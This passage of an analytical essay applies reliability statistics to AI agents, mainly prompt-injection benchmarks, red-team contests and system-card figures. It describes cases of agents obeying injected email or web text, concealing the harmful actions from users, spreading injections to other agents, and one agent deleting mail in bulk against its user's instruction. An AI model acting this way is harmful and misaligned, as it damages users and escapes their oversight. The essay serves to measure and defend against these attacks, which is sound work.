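The 95% bound of $3/n$ means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than one chance in 20 of completing $n$ actions without a failure. It doesn't mean that the failure rate $p$ has a 95% chance of being below $3/n$, and it isn't an estimate of $p$, which could be far lower or even zero. For a 99% bound, 4.6 replaces 3. The approximation is slightly too high for short records. After ten actions without a failure, it gives a bound of 30%, while the exact formula, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, gives 26%.

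For the agent that takes 18,250 actions a year, clean records of different lengths leave these possibilities open:

| Clean actions in a row | 95% upper bound on $p$ | Expected failures a year at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 548 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 55 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.55 |
| 5.5 million | 5.5 in 10 million | 0.01 |

At 50 actions a day, a user who has watched an agent carry out 1,000 actions without a failure has watched it for about three weeks. That is not enough to rule out an average of one failure a week. The bottom row shows the failure rate that would keep the yearly risk within 1%. One person would need about 300 years of use at the same pace, without a failure, to demonstrate that rate.

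An agent can meet the limit and still be likely to fail this test. If its true rate were exactly 5.5 in 10 million, it would average three failures in 5.5 million actions and would have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. If one failure occurs, the upper bound becomes about $4.7/n$, and the testers can still support the same claim, but they would need around 8.6 million actions in total.

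A provider with a million users like this one gets through 5.5 million actions in less than three hours, but finding out which of them failed is difficult. One person spending a minute on each action would need about 45 working years to check them all. Relying on complaints takes less work but gives a weaker bound. If users notice and report only a share $d$ of failures, and the provider has received no reports after $n$ actions, the bound is $3/(dn)$. With one failure in ten reported, 5.5 million actions without a complaint give only as tight a bound as 550,000 checked actions without a failure. Relying on complaints also exposes users to the risk that the test is meant to measure.

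Software engineers ran into this limit long before there were AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed systems such as aircraft flight controls, which might be required to fail no more than once in a billion hours, or over 100,000 years. They showed that if testers have no other grounds for confidence, a period without failures gives only about an even chance of another failure-free period of the same length.

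The same result holds for actions. Suppose that before the trial, every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After $n$ clean actions, the chance that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After a month of 1,500 actions without a failure, the chance of another such month is 50%, and the chance of a year without a failure is under 8%.

Users usually know something about an agent before they test it. A user who knows that thousands of other people rely on the same agent has good reason to think that it doesn't fail half the time. The formula gives better odds if the calculation starts from lower failure rates, but the extra confidence then comes from the other evidence and is only as good as that evidence. Testing alone can't supply that confidence when the failure rate is very low. Some kinds of evidence do much better than testing. If an agent's token doesn't allow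 it to delete mail, and the mail service enforces this, we don't need 5.5 million trials to show that the agent won't delete any.

### How many trials were there?

The rule of three requires independent trials, and it can be hard to tell how many trials in a test are independent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of the model as a browser agent, with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at prompt injection in each. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If all of them are independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.23% per attempt. But the ten attempts in each scenario involve the same web page and the same task. If they tend to succeed or fail together, there were only 129 independent trials, and the upper bound is 2.3% for the share of scenarios in which an attacker with ten attempts would succeed.

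The higher bound is safer to use. In the computer-use test described earlier, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios. If Anthropic had left that scenario out, the test would have shown no successful attacks in thousands of attempts, even though the agent had a serious weakness. Both bounds also apply only to attackers about as skilled and persistent as the one in the test.

Even when there are plenty of failures, the choice of what to treat as one observation can change the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks, in which overstepping would do direct harm in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would do direct harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not. When Zhang and colleagues treated each pair of tasks as one observation, a difference this large would arise by chance 12% of the time, and they reported no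 significant difference. Each pair of tasks had produced 24 pairs of runs, and treating every run as independent lowers that probability to 0.2%, which would suggest that agents are more careful when harm is possible.

A public challenge in 2026 produced a much longer run without failures, for an agent with a mailbox. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes giving an agent an email address, posting the address on a popular technology forum and inviting people to make the agent reveal the contents of a secret file. The agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions included about 15 lines telling it never to reveal the file or follow commands in emails. In three days it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June there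 had been 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret.

If the 6,000 failed attempts are treated as independent, the success rate is below 0.05%. Counting the 2,000 people instead of their emails raises the bound to 0.15%, which is more realistic because emails from the same person are often related. For example, one sender submitted 20 variations in four minutes.

Neither figure accounts for how the agent's behavior changed during the test. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails as probable injection attempts, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. From then on, each attempt was made on an agent that already suspected a test, so the attempts were not independent trials. In an ordinary mailbox, a malicious email might arrive among hundreds of invoices and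 invitations that the agent is supposed to act on, with nothing to make it suspicious. An agent that skips suspicious-looking mail is also not much use to someone who needs their mail answered.

Most attackers sent one message and gave up, and Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Willison takes the result as a sign that training has made these attacks much harder, which seems right. He still advises against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

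### Thousands of attacks that may be the same attack

Testers can generate thousands of attacks with software, but those attacks may not be varied. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write prompt injections. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

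He and colleagues then trained copies of the model to resist each collection and exposed them to three kinds of attack that neither program had used. The larger collection, PISmith's, gave the weaker defence in three of the four combinations of model and training method. With one training method, the most effective new attack succeeded in 47.5% of test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

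The "three out of four" result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there were only 40 test tasks. The large gap is 19 tasks against 11. The other three comparisons are 11 against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6, differences of one or two tasks that could easily be chance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, also points out that simple attacks had already succeeded on these 40 tasks against the unprotected Qwen3-4B model. The percentages therefore don't measure how often attacks succeed in general.

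The attacks provide better evidence. He and colleagues used a language model to describe the method behind each successful attack, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished and then giving a new one. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the methods found so far explained a separate set of attacks. If a program kept discovering new methods, its score should have kept rising as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on a second model. PISmith's score stopped improving early in the run, while the number of successful attacks kept growing.

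When He and colleagues rewarded a third program for finding methods that were not yet in its collection, it reached about 0.60 and 0.77, which suggests that there were more methods to find. The scores depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as the same method, so the exact values are not very reliable. But the explanation fits an earlier report by RL-Hammer's developers, who rewarded their own program for variety and found that it earned the reward by changing capital letters and wording or adding irrelevant text to the same basic attack.

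The upper bound from the rule of three is much higher when the attacks tested are variations of one another. Suppose an agent resists 7,000 attacks generated by another program. If the attacks are independent, the upper bound on their success rate is 0.04%. If they are rewordings of 30 methods, the bound is closer to 10%. A vendor that advertises thousands of failed attacks should be able to say how many different methods those attacks used.

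### A test mailbox and a real one

Even independent, varied and carefully checked trials can measure the wrong failure rate, because $p$ depends on the conditions in which the agent acts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI security researcher at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her overflowing inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. *Rookie Mistake* recounts that the agent began deleting messages in bulk and continued while she tried to stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer hosting it and shut it down there.

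Yue had reason to trust the arrangement because, by her account, it had worked for weeks on a small test mailbox. Her real mailbox was so much larger that the software had to condense the earlier part of the conversation to make room, and the condensed version omitted her instruction not to act without approval.

If the agent had taken 50 actions a day on the small test mailbox for three weeks, the rule of three would have correctly put its failure rate on that mailbox below 0.3%. But if the mailbox never filled the space available to the model, the agent had never worked from a condensed conversation, which was the condition that caused the deletions. More successes on the test mailbox would not have tested that condition. Zhang and colleagues include this kind of overload among their sources of pressure, but their runs last at most 35 turns, so they too could miss a failure that takes hours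 of work to appear.

A more informative trial would have used the full mailbox with a read-only token. The agent would have had the same number of messages to handle, and its attempts to delete them would have failed harmlessly and shown up in the log.

A clean record also stops counting when the agent changes. If the provider replaces the model every three months, a user with 50 actions a day collects about 4,500 clean actions before starting again. That rules out failure rates above 0.07%, but a rate at that limit would still mean about 12 failures a year.

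## Attackers who can try again

An agent that sometimes picks the wrong recipient will keep doing so at about the same rate as long as its work and model stay the same. Prompt injection is less predictable because an attacker is trying to cause the failure. If a hostile email does nothing, the attacker can send another, change the wording, or try a different mailbox.

### Four factors

The risk of prompt injection depends on four factors. In a year, an agent reads $N$ items, such as emails, web pages and shared documents. A share $a$ of them carry an attack, the agent obeys a share $c$ of those attacks, and a share $h$ of the obeyed attacks cause harm. The expected number of harmful injections is

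$$N \times a \times c \times h$$

As with $np$, the chance of at least one can't be higher than this.

Suppose a mailbox agent reads 35 items a day, or 12,775 a year. One item in 1,000 carries an attack, the agent obeys 0.2% of attacks, and half of the obeyed attacks cause harm. These numbers are illustrative, though the 0.2% and the 3.1% used below come from a benchmark discussed later.

| Situation | Expected harmful injections a year |
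|---|---|
| As described | 0.013 |
| Someone sends 100 more attacks | 0.11 |
| The agent obeys 3.1% of attacks instead of 0.2% | 0.20 |
| Both of these changes | 1.7 |
| Both, but only 1 in 100 obeyed attacks can cause harm | 0.035 |

An attacker can raise $N$, $a$ and $c$. The user decides how much work to give the agent, but anyone who knows the email address can raise $N$ by sending it more to read, and each hostile message also raises $a$, the share that carries an attack. The agent may read these messages without the user knowing. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes EchoLeak, a vulnerability identified in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 that could make Copilot process a crafted email in the background and leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything. To raise $c$, an attacker can keep rewriting a text until it works, or reuse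 one that has worked for another attacker.

The share of obeyed attacks that cause harm, $h$, depends mostly on what the agent's credentials allow. An agent with a read-only token cannot delete a mailbox, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

Because attackers control so much of this, a year without attacks is weak evidence about the next one. If the agent reads its 12,775 items in a year and none carries an attack, the rule of three puts the share of hostile items probably below 0.023%, or three a year. That bound applies to later years only if the same sort of people keep sending the same sort of mail. In Irarrázaval's public challenge, described earlier, the agent received 4,000 emails within three days of its address appearing on a forum. Other people also have a reason to copy an attack that works on a popular agent, so attacks can become much more frequent just as they become more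 effective.

### One account or many

Repeated attempts on one account are hard to hide. Willison reports that the 6,000 attempts in Irarrázaval's challenge cost $500 in model usage and that Google suspended the agent's account because so much mail was arriving.

An attacker can also reach many agents with a single injection. According to Anthropic, one placed in a public web page or shared document can affect any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target. Each account then receives only one attempt, and no user notices anything like 6,000 hostile emails.

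Suppose that 10,000 agents read the same page and that the average attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. The expected number of compromised accounts is 20. But the agents may all run the same model, so they are likely to react to the same text in similar ways. Perhaps one text in 250 compromises 5,000 accounts and the rest compromise none, which still averages 20 accounts per text.

An attacker who uses the same product can also test attacks privately on their own account, as often as they like. The victim may see only the final version. That version may still fail, because the victim's mailbox and instructions will differ from the attacker's.

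Some injected texts may spread by themselves. Cross, citing a report by the security company Adversa AI, describes tests in simulated environments in which OpenAI found injections that made agents copy the attack into their email replies, files and Slack messages. Whether a real outbreak grew would depend on how many new agents each compromised agent compromises. If an agent passes the text to 50 others and each obeys it with a probability of 0.2%, it compromises 0.1 new agents on average, and the attack dies out. At 3.1% the average is 1.55, and the attack grows. The threshold in this example is 2%, so a modest change in how often agents obey could determine whether an attack compromises a handful of agents or a very large number.

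### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Much of the public evidence about $c$ comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. It designed one of these contests with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation collaborated on it. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the Center, calls the same kind of attack "agent hijacking".

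*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Contestants could not see the models' names. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer through its screen, and using tools such as email. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent messages. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

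An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. Participants could try an attack privately and request a verdict only if it looked promising, so the 12.8% success rate covers only the 67,634 attacks on which they requested verdicts. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports both a 100% success rate and one violation in every 25 chats (4%) for tests of 50 agents on Gray Swan's platform. The 100% must refer to something larger than a chat, such as an agent or a scenario.

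The headline rates are also lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attacks that the agent hid from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have taken the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hidden the attack in a little over half of those. The same reasoning gives Claude Opus 4.5 a harmful-action rate of roughly 2%, compared with a headline rate of 0.5%. Concealed attacks are worse because the user can't respond to them, but a user still loses their archive if the agent deletes it openly.

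Attacks succeeded most often in scenarios with tools such as email and shopping, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with how often attacks on them succeeded, and with only 13 models, that correlation could easily have been chance.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes this as a sign that more effort always produces more successes. That is true of the contest as a whole, but part of the rise came from participants reusing working attacks on new scenarios and models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who keeps trying one model in one scenario might see diminishing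 returns.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone can download and run. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every selected attack had already succeeded at least once.

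Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. In his own article, Dziemian concludes that someone who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. That conclusion is too strong for 44 attacks with success rates as low as 44%, but such an attacker would have a good start on other models.

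A user therefore can't assume that an attacker needs access to the same model. An attack that has worked before may also fail when it is repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally succeeded against, the success rate was at least 50% but not close to 100%. At that rate, an attacker with an effective text may need to send it only twice.

### Success within *k* attempts

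The usual measure of a persistent attacker's chance of eventually getting through is success within $k$ attempts. This is the probability that at least one of $k$ attacks works in a given scenario, averaged over the scenarios. A success rate per attempt doesn't give this probability.

Anthropic reports this measure in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The benchmark is a follow-up to the public contest by the same organisers. It has 28 new scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending money, and contains 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed if each had exactly the single-attempt success rate.

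| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | If the 15 were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol than with 15 attempts on Claude Opus 5. Against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time.

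For all three models in the table, the risk grows more slowly than the cumulative formula predicts. Some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard, so further attempts often repeat a success in an easy scenario or a failure in a hard one. The pattern was clearer for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 100 would have succeeded 99% of the time.

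This is partly good news, since it means some situations withstand many attacks. But the average can be misleading. A score of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could mean a 2% risk in every scenario, or a 56% risk in one and none in the other 27. A user whose agent does the kind of work in the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

The 2.0% figure is the chance that one attacker with 15 attempts succeeds in one scenario, not a yearly risk. The yearly risk depends on how many such attackers target the agent. It is zero if none do, and if ten do, the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 20%.

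### Which figures can be compared

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the published safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they reported injection results too differently for quick comparisons to be reliable. For example, Anthropic used Gray Swan's tests and its own browser test, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation of connected services. More developers now report Gray Swan results, but those results don't all come from the same attacks.

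OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of a Gray Swan test with 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. On Anthropic's set of 1,130 attacks, the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. Because the same model's results differ between the two sets, Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards on, whereas Anthropic tested its models without additional safeguards.

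Gray Swan launched its own public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of prompt injection within 15 attacks, at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the measure covers 15 different attacks, not 15 repetitions of one.

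Open-weight models generally did worse. Someone who runs one on their own computer also goes without any safeguards a provider would add around it, unless they build their own.

Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. But it has business reasons to draw attention to these attacks, because it sells testing and protection against them, and AI developers sponsored its contest. It also developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have gotten it a good score.

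OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. The failure rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive through content the agent reads, fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. For direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of only about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the indirect rates are relevant to someone worried about strangers' emails.

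OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, improves substantially on its predecessor, and shows the indirect result in a chart. Cross gives the score as 97.13%, based on the research blog CellCog's reading of the system card, and 95.80% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Cross dates OpenAI's report to 7 October, but OpenAI's change log dates the GPT-6 Sol results to 22 September. If the 97.13% is right, 2.87% of these attacks still succeed against GPT-6 Sol, about 14 times the rate for Astra and only about a quarter below the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

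These internal scores also partly reflect how well the models learned to resist one particular attacker. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it says became highly resistant to them as a result, and continued this approach with Astra. Astra's 0.21% failure rate would give about a 3% chance of at least one failure over 15 independent attempts, but Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that outside attackers find weaknesses that GPT-Red doesn't.

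| Test | Who reports it | Results | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 Gray Swan attacks, within 15 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Opus 4.8 5.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% | Models in this row, allowing for different safeguards |
| 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, within 15 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% | These two models |
| Gray Swan tracker, within 15 | Gray Swan, through press reports | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% | Models in the tracker |
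| GPT-Red indirect attacks, per query | OpenAI; Cross for GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%, GPT-6 Sol 2.87%, Astra 0.21% | OpenAI models only |

Even within a row, the comparison may not be entirely fair. On Anthropic's benchmark, other developers' models ran through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Such safeguards would improve those models' results, so they can't explain why the models did worse than Claude. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because participants had attacked that model directly when they created the attacks. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that succeeded on their own models to train against, and keeps some data back for later tests. A developer that has trained on such attacks will have an advantage when similar ones appear in a benchmark.

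### Are the tests too easy or too harsh?

A fixed set of attacks can make an agent look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Zou likewise argues that tests with predefined attacks create a false sense of security. The 1,130 attacks came from a contest in early 2026, months before the release of Claude Opus 5, so nobody had adapted them to that model's responses.

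Anthropic accepts this criticism of fixed sets and also runs tests with attackers that refine their methods. It considers these tests harsher than real life because the attacker practises on the test scenarios. A real attacker knows less about the target and risks detection by repeating an attack.

This is a reasonable argument for an agent a company has built for itself, with its own tools and instructions. It is weaker for a product that millions of people use with the same settings, because an attacker can learn a lot about the product by using it. The risk of detection also matters less to an attacker who practises on their own account or plants one text on a public page.

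Some of the adaptive tests are also less adaptive than their name suggests. In the coding test, Anthropic used an automated attacker against Claude Opus 5 that had practised on earlier models. In the browser test, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts when Claude Opus 5 had no safeguards, and in none when the strongest safeguards were on. The 3.70% rate is far higher than the 0.2% on the fixed set, though the scenarios differ. When Anthropic published the card, it was still preparing a programme to pay outsiders for successful attacks on the new model.

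The contest's conditions also made attacks easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Few real attackers would have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But participants could not send a follow-up after seeing how the agent responded, whereas someone corresponding with a mailbox agent could. The rates therefore don't measure how well an attack spread over several messages would work.

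Dziemian and colleagues also warn that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside items a day. That is true for a large service, but the 0.5% rate applies only to items that carry an attack. At that rate, an agent that reads 1,000 emails a day would be hijacked about five times a day if every email carried an attack, and about twice a year if one in 1,000 did.

Developers have been reducing $c$ quickly. The rate within 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and by more than two-thirds between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Users benefit automatically as long as the provider keeps the model up to date. But they can't tell how many attackers will come or how good the attackers' next text will be, so any yearly risk estimate based on today's $c$ may be badly wrong. It is safer to choose permissions by assuming that one attack will eventually succeed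 and asking what the agent could then do with the account.

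## Why failures cluster and how that changes the total

The formula for cumulative risk assumes that every occasion carries the same chance of failure. Prompt injection tests are a convenient place to check this, because the attacker makes a fixed number of attempts in each scenario. In the coding test of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, with extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If that rate held in all 40 scenarios, the chance of breaking any one of them within 200 attempts would be

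$$1-(1-0.0056)^{200}\approx 0.67$$

and the attacker should have broken about 27 scenarios. It broke 13. In the computer-use test, a rate of 0.54% predicts at least one success in about nine of the 14 scenarios, but all the successes, about 15 of them, came in a single scenario.

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If every coding scenario had the same rate and the attempts were independent, the attacker would break 13 or fewer in about six tests out of a million. Anthropic's results for its other models, under the same conditions, miss the prediction in the same direction:

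| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios the formula predicts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40 scenarios) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 27 | 13 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 24 | 8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 19 | 7 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 40 | 23 |
| Computer use (14 scenarios) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 9 | 1 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 11 | 4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 14 | 4 |
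| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 14 | 7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 shows the clustering most clearly. It failed on 7.03% of attempts. If every attempt carried that same risk independently, a scenario would have about one chance in two million of getting through 200 attempts without a failure, yet 17 of the 40 coding scenarios did. The other 23 had about 24 failures each on average.

As in the tests discussed earlier, some scenarios may be much harder to break than others, or similar attacks may succeed and fail together. The published counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but either one concentrates the failures in fewer places than the formula predicts.

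### Two groups of accounts with the same average

Failures can also cluster by user. Suppose the agents on 10,000 accounts fail, on average, in 0.1% of their actions. Every account might have that rate, or 95% of the accounts might have a rate of zero and the other 5% a rate of 2%. The risky accounts could be those with very large mailboxes, like the one where Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait for approval.

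After 500 actions per account, the expected total is 5,000 failures either way. If every account has the same rate, the formula applies, and 39% of accounts have had at least one failure, usually just one. If the rates are split, only 5% of accounts have had a failure, but those 500 accounts have had about ten each.

The gap depends on how many actions the agents have taken and how uneven the rates are. This table adds a milder case, in which the accounts' rates are spread evenly between zero and 0.2%:

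| Actions per account | Every account at 0.1% | Rates from 0 to 0.2% | 5% of accounts at 2%, the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 500 | 39% | 37% | 5.0% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 90% | 5.0% |

The formula is adequate for the first few dozen actions, even when failure rates differ greatly between accounts. Later, nearly all the risky accounts have already failed once, and further failures affect the same people. Mild differences between accounts hardly matter until the number of actions is very large.

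Averaging over accounts that differ from each other causes the error. Differences between actions within one account matter much less, as shown earlier.

In the split example, halving every agent's failure rate would halve the number of failures, but almost 5% of accounts would still be affected after 500 actions. Finding and fixing what the risky accounts have in common would remove the failures altogether. A provider that looks only at the average rate has no reason to search for a shared cause.

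Clustering also lets users estimate future risk from an account's record. A user who doesn't know which group their account is in starts with a 5% chance of being in the risky one. Only 1.8% of risky accounts get through 200 actions without a failure, so after 200 clean actions the chance falls to about one in 1,100. If the agent fails, the account must be in the risky group, and the user should expect about ten more failures in the next 500 actions. If every account had the same known failure rate, the record would not change the estimate.

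Real accounts won't divide this neatly. Still, a user whose agent has just failed has some reason to think their account is more prone to failures than average, and should look for the cause before letting the agent continue.

### Why averaging the rates gives the wrong answer

Over 500 actions, an account with a 0.1% failure rate has a 39% chance of at least one failure. Moving 19 such accounts to a zero rate removes 39 percentage points of risk from each, while moving one account to 2% adds only about 61 points, because its chance of failure can't exceed 100%. The expected number of failures stays the same because the account at 2% fails repeatedly, but its later failures don't add to the number of accounts affected.

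In mathematical terms, the chance of a clean record, $(1-p)^n$, is a convex function of $p$: its graph curves upwards. Its second derivative is $n(n-1)(1-p)^{n-2}$, which is never negative when $n$ is at least 2. For any convex function, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average (Jensen's inequality). If $\bar p$ is the average failure rate over all accounts, then

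$$\text{average of }(1-p)^n \;\ge\; (1-\bar p)^n$$

If each account's own actions are independent, the formula either matches or overstates the share of accounts that have a failure. It matches when every account has the same failure rate.

This explanation works only if the formula holds within each account or scenario and fails only in the average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* on repeated attempts to get AI models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The models included versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini that are now old. For each request, the chance that the model had not yet complied fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average of that chance across the requests fell much more slowly.

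For most of the models, the average followed a power law. Suppose a tenth of the requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts each. If every request had the same success rate, another 1,000 attempts would leave a tenth of that tenth, or 1%. Under a power law in which the remainder is proportional to one over the number of attempts, they would leave 5%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when enough requests have success rates very close to zero. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception because attackers broke it on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no very resistant requests to slow the average down.

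### Long tasks as repeated chances to fail

Task length is another kind of exposure, since a longer task gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the accumulation formula to tests by METR, a research non-profit. METR times skilled people on software tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It summarises an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR (2026) warns that the time horizon is not how long an agent can work independently.

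Ord's hypothesis was that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, given that it has succeeded up to then. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of $t$ minutes is

$$2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of completing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord argued that this would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them failed the whole task. This pattern would also suggest that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

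The hypothesis can be tested because it implies that $T_{50}$ determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon, for example, should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 0.322, times $T_{50}$. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the hypothesis much worse. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon on the original set of 170 tasks at 289 minutes, so the hypothesis predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Under the hypothesis, the agent should fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's estimate is 20%.

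The 289 minutes is a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes, because the set contained few long tasks. In a later note, METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But even if the 50% horizon were only 110 minutes, a constant hazard would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, which is still longer than the estimated 27. The 27 minutes is also uncertain, and so is the size of the gap, but the gap is large enough to count against a single constant hazard.

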